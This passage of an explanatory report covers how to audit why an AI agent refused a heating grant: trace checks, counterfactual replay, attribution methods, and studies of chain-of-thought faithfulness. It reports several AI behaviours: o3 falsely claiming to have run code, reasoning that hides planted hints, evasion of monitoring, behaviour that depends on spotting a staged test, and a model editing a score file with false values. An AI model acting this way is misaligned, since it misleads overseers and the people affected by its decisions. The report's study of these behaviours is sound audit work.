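Raza and colleagues also give a formula for what they call faithfulness:

score = (number of cited documents that the agent retrieved) / (number of cited documents).

The heating letter cites Rule 4.2 and the payslip. The agent retrieved both, so the letter scores 2/2 = 1. The letter would get the same score if the note alone had caused the refusal. The formula can detect an invented source, but it covers only the first of the three conditions that Wallat and colleagues set for a faithful citation.

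### What a trace proves

A complete trace proves what information the agent received and what it did. In the heating case, it proves that the note was in the model's input, and it would show whether the agent asked about deductible housing costs.

Tracing a decision back to its evidence can also expose false reports of completed work. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often told users it had run code, although it had no tool for doing so in the tests. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. Without tools, o3 was not strictly an agent, and newer models may behave differently. But the case shows how convincing an invented account of work can be, and an agent with a code tool could also claim to have run code when it hadn't.

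This is simple to check. If the heating letter stated that the city had consulted the population register, an official would look in the trace for a register query and a successful result. The surrounding software must write the trace, because a trace written by the model may contain the same invention as the letter. The trace must also cover every route to the register, since otherwise a missing entry proves little. The check applies only to actions outside the model. It cannot verify a claim that the agent "carefully weighed" the applicant's circumstances, because no tool call would record such weighing.

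Because a trace does not show which of the retrieved documents mattered, someone has to change the file and see what the agent does.

### Replaying a decision with one thing changed

Researchers call this counterfactual replay. An investigator restores the recorded state at some step, removes or alters one item, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the outcome with the original. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the effect of an event *e* in a run τ as

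Δ*U*(*e*) = *U*(τ) − *U*(τ without *e*),

where *U* scores the outcome. For the heating grant, *U* can be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a grant. Because the agent may not do the same thing twice, the investigator repeats both versions and compares averages.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a careful way to do this, which it uses to test explanations of why an agent failed a task. The software first carries out every recorded action again from the starting state and confirms that each result matches the record byte for byte. It then replaces the action that supposedly caused the failure and lets the agent finish five times. As a placebo, it also restores the same step with the *original* action and lets the agent finish another five times. The estimated effect is

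success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

An agent might recover on a second attempt by luck or because restarting it changes something. Without the placebo runs, the investigator would credit the replacement with those recoveries too.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) says that replay has to reconstruct the recorded history, after which the agent may continue differently. The accuracy of that reconstruction should be measured, but often isn't. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compares several replay methods and finds that one of them, Causal Agent Replay, was validated only on two synthetic models, with no figure for how often replayed actions matched the originals. Another, REFLECT, has no reported measure of replay accuracy.

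Suppose the city reruns the heating case from the point where the search returned its documents, 20 times for each version of the file. The agent refuses in 18 runs with the file unchanged and in 2 with the note removed. When the city puts the note back and lowers the income to 2,310 euros, the agent again refuses in 18. This agent refuses because of the note, and the income cited in its letter makes no difference.

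However, the applicant's own letter came from a single run. Replay estimates how likely the agent was to refuse her under each version of the file, but it does not establish what caused the refusal in that run. If the agent sometimes refuses without the note too, it might have refused her in that run even if the note had been missing.

Five runs of each version are enough to detect a fall in the chance of refusal from 0.9 to 0.1, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would be easy to miss. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of that smaller difference of 0.2 is √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)/*n*), which is about 0.24 for five runs and 0.05 for a hundred. A city that reports "no effect" after five runs has therefore ruled out only large effects.

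The investigator also has to decide what counts as removing an item. Deleting the payslip leaves an application with no proof of income, and a sensible agent might refuse it for that reason alone. Changing the figure to 2,310 euros is a better test, if the investigator changes it everywhere it appears. Deleting the note is more natural because most files have no such note, but it also shortens the input and moves the other documents. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* warns that changing one factor does not by itself establish a cause, and asks researchers to state their controls and possible confounders. The city could control for length and position by replacing the note with an irrelevant one of the same length.

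Another variant, which *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* calls a provenance swap, keeps an item's wording and changes only its apparent source. If the agent refuses when a caseworker recommends refusal but ignores the same sentence from an unknown sender, it is deferring to the caseworker's authority, and the city would know to correct that.

### When either item would have been enough

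Replaying the decision with one item removed is misleading if either the income or the note is enough for the agent to refuse. Here, "removing" the payslip means changing its figure to 2,310 euros. Suppose the chance of refusal is 0.1 with neither item and 0.9 with either or both. Removing just one item leaves the chance at 0.9, so the replays wrongly suggest that neither item affects the decision.

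Removing either the note or the payslip leaves the other, so the chance of refusal stays at 0.9. This method, called leave-one-out, therefore gives each item a score of zero, even though removing both cuts the chance to 0.1.

Shapley values, the averages behind the SHAP method, divide that difference of 0.8 between the items. They imagine adding the items in every possible order and average what each contributes:

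- If the payslip comes first, it raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.9 and contributes 0.8. The note then contributes nothing.
- If the note comes first, it contributes 0.8 and the payslip nothing.

Each item's average is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and the two values add up to the full 0.8.

Leave-one-out shows whether correcting one item alone would have helped the applicant, and here neither correction would have. The Shapley value splits the blame between the items under a particular rule. Neither method simply identifies the cause of the refusal. The two leave-one-out scores of zero would wrongly suggest that neither item mattered, and no single change to the file moves the chance of refusal by the Shapley value of 0.4. Very different agents can also produce the same Shapley values, as the table shows.

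| How the agent decides | Chance of refusal: neither item | One item | Both items | Leave-one-out score of each | Effect of adding one item to neither | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either item is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each item adds some weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| It needs both items | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Applicants refused by these agents need different advice. If the agent refuses only when both items are present, an applicant can reverse the decision by correcting either one. She must correct both if either is enough for a refusal. With only two items, the city should run the agent on all four versions of the file, with and without each item, and report the results, which contain more information than any score computed from them.

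Shapley values also depend on how the file is divided into items. If the city had scanned the note twice, there would be three items, any one of them enough for a refusal, and each would get 0.8/3, or about 0.27. The note's two copies would together get 0.53 and the payslip would drop from 0.4 to 0.27, although the agent had not changed. The investigator should therefore group copies of the same item before scoring. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers the same problem for teams of agents in which each member has a clone. Leave-one-out scores collapse there because the clone does the missing agent's work. They can mislead even without clones. In one of the paper's cases, the reference method credited three agents with 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0.

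Redundant evidence is common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) annotated 145 questions about single pages of long documents and found a second copy of the relevant fact for 30 of them. It then hid one copy of the fact, followed by all copies. The *redundancy effect* is the share of correct answers that stay correct when one copy is hidden but become wrong when all are. In these cases, a test that hid only one copy would wrongly suggest that the model hadn't needed the fact. One existing benchmark, built by hiding parts of a page, had kept 68% of the questions without a second copy but only 37% of those with one. Attribution methods may therefore look better on that benchmark than they would on ordinary files.

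The number of runs needed to try every combination grows quickly with the number of documents. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs for one decision. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, notes that trying every combination is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It adds that treating the documents as independent is unrealistic, since a search for one question tends to return overlapping texts.

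### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid most of these runs by sampling combinations at random. Their method divides the model's context into sources, usually sentences, and then works as follows:

1. It makes a random version of the context that keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, and repeats this 32 times or more.
2. For each version *v*, it computes *f*(*v*), the probability that the model would give its original response.
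3. It converts each probability to log-odds, *g*(*v*) = log(*f*(*v*)/(1 − *f*(*v*))), because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1 and a straight line can.
4. It fits a linear model, *g*(*v*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_d*v*_d, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing.

The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*_d|), which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. It also means that few runs are enough, because the number required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 random versions were enough to trace an answer about Antarctic weather to two sentences out of 98.

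Running 32 ablations takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response, by the paper's estimate, although they can run in parallel. Scoring further statements from the same response then takes very little compute.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of removing random sets of sentences. The tests used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. In another test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. That result is impressive but probably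 overstates how well the method works, since an instruction that takes over the whole response is easier to find than a note that only influences a decision.

The linear model handles redundant evidence poorly, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For the agent that refuses on either item, the log-odds of refusal are −2.2 with neither item and 2.2 otherwise. A straight-line fit to the four versions of the file, without the penalty, gives each item a weight of 2.2. These weights are better than two zeros because they show that both items matter. But the fitted line predicts that removing one item would lower the chance of refusal from 0.96 to 0.75, when it actually stays at 0.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few ablations to check such predictions before trusting the scores. More ablations may also be necessary, since *One Fact, Many Places* found ContextCite's rankings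 only moderately stable between 64 and 128 ablations.

Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In the paper's example, a text states that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" appears to refer to John. In a benefits file, removing a heading could make one family member's income appear to be another's.

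### MIRAGE and AT2

A different approach uses the model's internal signals. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, a two-step method.

The first step finds the words that depend on the documents. For each token *yᵢ* of the answer, MIRAGE compares the model's predictions with and without the documents:

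*mᵢ* = KL(*P* with documents ‖ *P* without documents).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the heating letter, "2,610" would score high because the model could hardly guess the figure without the payslip, while "euros" after it would score low. MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose score is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average.

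The second step connects each of these tokens to the documents. MIRAGE looks up the token *y*\* that the model would have written without them and scores each document token *cⱼ* by

*aⱼ* = ‖∇ⱼ(*p*(*yᵢ*) − *p*(*y*\*))‖.

The gradient ∇ⱼ measures how much a tiny change in the model's numerical representation of *cⱼ* would change the gap between the two probabilities. MIRAGE then cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top 5%. It needs an extra pass without the documents and a gradient calculation for each token it analyzes, but no large set of ablations.

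Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human labels on 1,144 test examples in five languages. Agreement was 83.4%, or 86.7% after they tuned a threshold on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2% when the researchers first translated everything into English. On longer answers by Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the F1 score for citation quality was 30.6 for the model's own citations and 45.6 for MIRAGE's. For Llama 2, MIRAGE raised the score only from 26.0 to 27.6, and precision fell.

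These figures mostly measure whether the cited documents support the answer. The human annotators judged this directly, and an entailment model graded the longer answers. A method that perfectly identified the documents the model had used would therefore lose points whenever the model used an unhelpful document or ignored a helpful one.

In one of the paper's own examples, a retrieved page explained that entering a code stops an alarm that someone has set off by accident, but the model wrote that entering the code *prevents* false alarms. MIRAGE attributed this sentence to no document, and Qi and colleagues count that as correct because the page does not support it. But the model may well have misread the page, and the *ContextCite* paper points out that a method for finding causes should identify a misread source. Removing the page and rerunning the model would have helped to show whether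 the page led to the error.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, combine the two approaches in a successor to ContextCite called AT2. Each attention head in a model gives weights to earlier tokens as it processes a new one. Simply averaging these weights predicts the effects of ablation well for some models and badly for others. AT2 learns how far to trust each head:

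score of source *i* = Σ θ_h × *A*_h(*i*),

where *A*_h(*i*) is the attention that head *h* pays to source *i* while the model writes the response, and θ_h is the learned weight for that head. To learn the weights, the researchers ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, at a cost of about 64,000 passes through the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single pass. The training cost equals that of using ContextCite with 32 ablations on 2,000 responses, so a city with 10,000 applications would save computing.

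AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from many fresh ablations, even when it was trained on general examples instead of the task being tested. It also successfully attributed answers to the model's earlier reasoning text. The tests used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Because AT2 learns a linear model to predict the effects of ablation, it should have the same difficulty with redundant evidence.

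### Long runs, trained-in knowledge and closed models

All of these attribution methods explain a piece of text given what came before it, which causes problems when an agent writes out its reasoning first. The *ContextCite* paper gives the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the document with the birth date hardly affects it, and the document gets little credit. Similarly, once the heating agent has written "the earlier recommendation was to refuse" in its chain of thought, deleting the note may no longer change the decision. The investigator has to delete the note at the step where it arrived and rerun the agent from there.

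*Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents that the agent saw at a search step, reruns the search from there, and repeats this for each document and each step. It concludes that how useful a document looks on its own does not predict how much it contributes to a search over several steps. The paper attributes any later difference to the deleted document "and to nothing else". That is justified only if the agent would have done exactly the same thing again with no document deleted. If its output varies between identical runs, placebo runs like those in *ReplayRCA* are necessary.

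Changing an early step can also lead the agent to take steps that the trace didn't record. Without the note, the heating agent might ask about deductible housing costs, which it didn't do in the original run. The trace contains no result for that query, and the housing database may have changed since. *ReplayRCA* avoids this problem by using a simulated environment that it can restore completely. For real services, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* points out that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing external systems require snapshots as well as a text record. The city would also need a test environment so that replaying an application didn't send another letter.

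Longer runs require more reruns. If an agent makes six searches and sees ten documents each time, there are 60 documents to delete, and rerunning the agent five times for each deletion takes 300 reruns, not counting placebo runs. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reduces the number of reruns by predicting the effect of each decision and replaying only a selected sample to correct the predictions. For a single disputed case, the city can avoid more reruns by testing only the items someone has reason to suspect.

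None of these methods can remove what the model learned in training. If the agent refuses at the same rate whatever the file contains, every document will score zero, and the cause must lie in the model or its instructions. But two redundant documents also score zero when removed one at a time, so the investigator should remove all the suspected evidence together before concluding that the model or its instructions caused the refusal. Training can also contribute when a document has a clear effect. If deleting the note reverses the refusal, both the note and the model's tendency to defer to caseworkers contributed to it.

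Closed models limit which methods the city can use. MIRAGE needs gradients and AT2 needs attention weights, which are not normally available on a rented model. ContextCite needs only the probability of a given response, but many services don't supply that either. Counterfactual replay works with text alone, because the investigator can count refusals. But some providers withhold the model's full chain of thought, in which case the city can rerun an application from the beginning but cannot restore the exact state in the middle of a run.

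## Whether the stated reasoning produced the decision

Suppose a replay of the heating case shows that the old case note, not the payslip, made the agent refuse. The city can then compare this result with the chain of thought in the trace, which the agent wrote before deciding. That text describes how the agent reached the refusal only if three connections hold, and each can fail independently.

| Connection | How it fails | Heating example |
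|---|---|---|
| From the real basis of the decision to the stated reasoning | Omission | The note moves the agent, but its reasoning discusses only income |
| From the stated reasoning to the stated conclusion | Invalid inference | The agent writes that 2,310 euros is under the ceiling, then concludes that it should refuse |
| From the stated conclusion to the action | Mismatch | The agent concludes that it should grant, then enters a refusal |

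An official who reads the trace carefully can find an invalid inference or a mismatch but not an omission, so researchers look for omissions with experiments.

### Planting a hint

The usual experiment adds an influence that the researchers already know about:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The researchers ask it again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
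4. They check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgment rate is the share of the kept cases that pass step 4. Suppose the city adds a note recommending refusal to 100 files that qualify, and the agent now refuses 40 of them. If the agent acknowledges the note in its reasoning for 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The 60 files where the note changed nothing don't count, so this rate doesn't mean that the agent's reasoning is misleading in three-quarters of all decisions.

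Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), nostalgebraist describes the method as building sets of similar cases that differ in one biasing feature. The feature affected the model's answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it.

Those models reasoned in writing only because a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that such models mention cues significantly more often than other models. But in Anthropic's 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models usually left the hint out. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%,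 according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Five kinds added a sentence or tag to the question, and these changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The sixth moved the target answer to first place in the list, which changed too few answers to analyse.

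Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. Young also scored the same cases with a program that searched for keywords and sent any text containing none of them to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Cases | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
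|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two scores for the professor differ by 43 points. The keyword search accepted any text that mentioned the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. A model might write that a professor favours B and that it will work the problem out independently, then produce an argument for B because of the hint. Likewise, a search for the word "recommendation" would count the heating agent's explanation as honest if the agent mentioned the earlier recommendation in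 the file, wrote that only the rule matters, and then refused because of the recommendation.

The old case note most resembles the first two hints in the table, which appeal to an earlier answer or to somebody's authority. The judge found the fewest acknowledgments for those two hints. The heating agent might therefore also rely on the note without acknowledging it, though exam questions are very different from benefits files, so the result may not carry over.

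DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader standard, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. An acknowledgment rate therefore depends on the model, the wording of the hint and the judge. Young had no human labels to check which scoring method was more accurate. The experiment also compared single runs with and without the hint, so a few answers may have changed for other reasons. It gives no rates for closed commercial models, which a city would be most likely to rent, because it didn't include any.

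The final answers mentioned the hints much less often than the chains of thought did. Keyword matching alone found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. "Suppress" is probably too strong, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and gave them little reason to discuss anything else. But the heating applicant receives only the letter, and a caseworker who reads only letters would miss even the influences that the agent had written down in its chain of thought.

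A hint can also change an explanation without changing the decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models judge pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by older software. They kept the summaries fixed and showed correct source labels, swapped labels, an irrelevant badge or no labels. When the verdict stayed the same, they measured how far the explanation had moved towards the label, and they report substantial rationalization. To check for this, the city would compare the letters as well as the outcomes when it reruns a file without the note.

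### Contradictory answers without a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unstated influences in ordinary questions, because real files don't contain sentences that researchers wrote to mislead a model. It asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. One answer must be yes and the other no, so if a model regularly gives the same answer to both, something other than the facts it cites is influencing its answers.

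In one pair of questions, researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in the run shown it correctly reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

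The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten runs per question. They flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

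GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of flagged pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude's figure makes it look somewhat better than it was, because on 27.1% of the questions it declined to answer at least once in ten runs. With a larger thinking budget, it declined less often and its share of flagged pairs rose slightly.

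A model might also contradict itself because the order of the names affects which facts it recalls. Its stated reasons would then be its real ones, but based on different facts each time. This explanation could cover many of the flagged pairs, since only the facts changed in a median of 52% of them across models. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the facts changed selectively, in ways that supported the answer. In a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the model kept the facts and changed only the argument, which different recall can't explain. They could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began.

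Ambiguous questions are another possible cause. Better filtering had already lowered the rates, which originally ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, to the published ones, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. For models that score well below 2%, this ambiguity might explain a good part of the few pairs flagged. The experiment shows convincingly that some models write reasons for answers they were already inclined to give. It is weaker evidence of how often the best models do so, and all the models tested are now old.

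The city could use the design without planting anything. It could ask the agent in one run whether an application should be granted and in another whether it should be refused, then check whether the agent says yes to both.

### A poker test of the other two connections

Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied invalid inferences and mismatches in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker. Poker suits the purpose because a program can calculate a reasonable move for each decision. The calculation compares a player's equity, roughly the chance of winning, with the pot odds:

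pot odds = cost of staying in / (pot + cost of staying in).

If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The agents' version of the rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (pay just enough to stay in).

Wang told agents to reason step by step, put their decision on a labelled line, and then give the action in a format the game software could execute. The labelled decision differed from the action in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang then tried to recover the decision from the free text instead, using a program that took the last phrase such as "should raise". This method gave mismatch rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite.

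Most of that difference is measurement error. Suppose the heating agent wrote, "I should grant this. With a higher income, I should refuse." A program that takes the last phrase as the conclusion would record a refusal, then report a mismatch when the agent entered a grant. The same program found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses. An auditor should check that she has correctly identified the agent's stated conclusion before she reports that the agent acted against it.

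The low rates are also limited as evidence, because the labelled line comes immediately before the action and the two are almost bound to agree. An agent that argued for calling throughout its reasoning and then wrote "raise" on both lines would count as consistent. A labelled decision therefore gives the city an easy check on the last step only.

To examine the inference itself, Wang had Haiku write out its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Of 1,928 complete responses, 731 differed from the reference move, and Wang could sort 653 of these by cause. In 37.8% of the 653, the equity estimate was off by more than 0.15, and another 28.8% were close decisions. In the remaining 218 (33.4%), Haiku had plausible figures and the correct rule but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In one, it put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, restated a rule that required a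 raise, and then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

All but one of the 218 misapplications (99.5%) were on the cautious side. Wang takes this as a sign of hedging, because difficulty with the arithmetic should produce errors in both directions. But raising is the boldest move available, so when the rule requires a raise, any error is on the cautious side. The 99.5% would be much weaker evidence of hedging if the rule required a raise most of the time.

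A follow-up test supports the hedging explanation better. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in 3.1% of decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku.

The rule is also a crude guide to poker, and a good player might well have called with that hand. Wang answers that the analysis compares the agent only with its own stated rule. This is mostly right, although Wang counted misapplications only among moves that differed from the reference. Even if calling was sensible, anyone who relied on the stated rule would have predicted the wrong move. All of this evidence comes from one single-author preprint about one game, and the test of inferences included only two models.

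Invalid inferences are harder to notice when the conclusion is right. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem was to find every *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then stated after "careful examination" that only *n* = 1 works. The answer is correct, but the model gave no proof. In a separate conversation, the same model classified this step as clearly invalid.

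An agent may also carry such a step into later decisions. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, point out that agents write their reasoning into memory and use it again. They score a run of *L* steps by

unfaithfulness = (number of steps with too little support) / *L*,

where support may come from the task, earlier steps or retrieved evidence. Suppose the heating agent guesses that a household has undeclared income, grants the application anyway because the payslip is clear, and saves the guess. Nobody has cause to look at a correct grant, and next year the agent may treat the guess as a fact. This score would catch the guess. It would not catch an omission, since every step that the agent did write could still have support.

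### How informative is written reasoning?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that researchers trust chains of thought too readily. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more favourable view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It agrees that people shouldn't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether the text contains enough information to monitor a model in practice. METR treats the text less as an account of the model's thinking and more as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning.

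This might work because a standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it must write something. It can take more steps by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. If a task requires this, part of the work has to appear in the text. Working out a household's income from twelve payslips, with deductions, might be such a task. The planted hints require very little work, because they supply the answer and the model only has to repeat a letter. A low acknowledgment rate for the hints is therefore weak evidence about harder tasks.

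Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the rest probably didn't produce it. They warn that the rest can still be true. For example, the heating agent might decide to refuse as soon as it reads the payslip and then correctly explain that the income is too high.

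One reply to METR's argument is that many official decisions are easy. An agent doesn't need a scratchpad to compare 2,610 with 2,400 or to defer to a note. Another reply is that written reasoning can be necessary without being complete. An agent might need to write out a long income calculation, and really use it, but leave out that the note led it to count a doubtful bonus as income, even though that choice decided the outcome.

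*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint studies equate omission with unfaithfulness, which assumes that a model's internal computation could be written out as a step-by-step narrative. This is a fair point about completeness, since no short text could list everything that affected an answer. It is less persuasive when one document reversed the decision, because the explanation could have mentioned that document in a single clause.

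nostalgebraist makes a comparative argument, which Arcuschin and colleagues summarise. Other ways of explaining a model have similar trouble with faithfulness, and they express less than a chain of thought does. Arcuschin and colleagues themselves conclude that written reasoning is better for discounting bad outputs than for certifying good ones. This seems the most useful position for the city. If the chain of thought mentions the note, an investigator knows what to remove in a replay. If it doesn't, she still has to test the note.

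Stated reasoning may also become more or less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads it is less able to detect what the model is doing. The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company also reports that Astra generally behaves better than Sol, so the finding doesn't show that Astra gives worse reasons for everyday decisions. But OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

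Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more processing between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. METR's argument depends on models needing to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and looped Transformers reduce that need.

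### Checking stated reasons against the model's internals

If a model does part of its reasoning without writing, an investigator could try to read it from the activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a method for this called the Jacobian lens. It takes the activations *h* at one layer and finds the words that they make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. The researchers measured how small changes at that layer affect the model's last layer and averaged the results over 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix *J*. The readout is

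word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)).

*W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to any one text. The result is a short list of words that the model tends to output in such a state, even if it doesn't output them this time.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8 without writing "spider", but "spider" appeared in the readout of its activations. When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. The swap is stronger evidence than the readout that "spider" affected the answer, because a word could appear in the activations without having any effect.

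The same two steps can reveal a reason that a model hasn't stated. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, had an opportunity to blackmail an executive but never did. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour apparently depended in part on signs that the situation was staged.

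An investigator could examine the heating refusal similarly, by checking whether words such as "refusal" or "recommendation" appear while the agent compares the income with the ceiling. They might appear only because the note is in the file, so she would then suppress them and see whether the agent grants an application that qualifies. Replay can already show that the note affects the decision, but this test could show when it does, even in a long run where the agent never writes about the note.

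The absence of a word proves little, however. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure approximately and incompletely. More importantly, much of what a model does bypasses these patterns. When the researchers deleted the most active ones throughout a text, Claude lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps but answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The hint experiments also used multiple-choice questions. If a hint or an old case note sways a model through automatic processing that bypasses these patterns, the lens might not reveal its influence.

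Interpreting the words that appear takes some guesswork too. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system that the scores measured. "Realistic" appeared as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" likely reflects an intention to make the data look plausible, but a single word could have other explanations. A city that rents a closed model would also have to trust the developer's readings.

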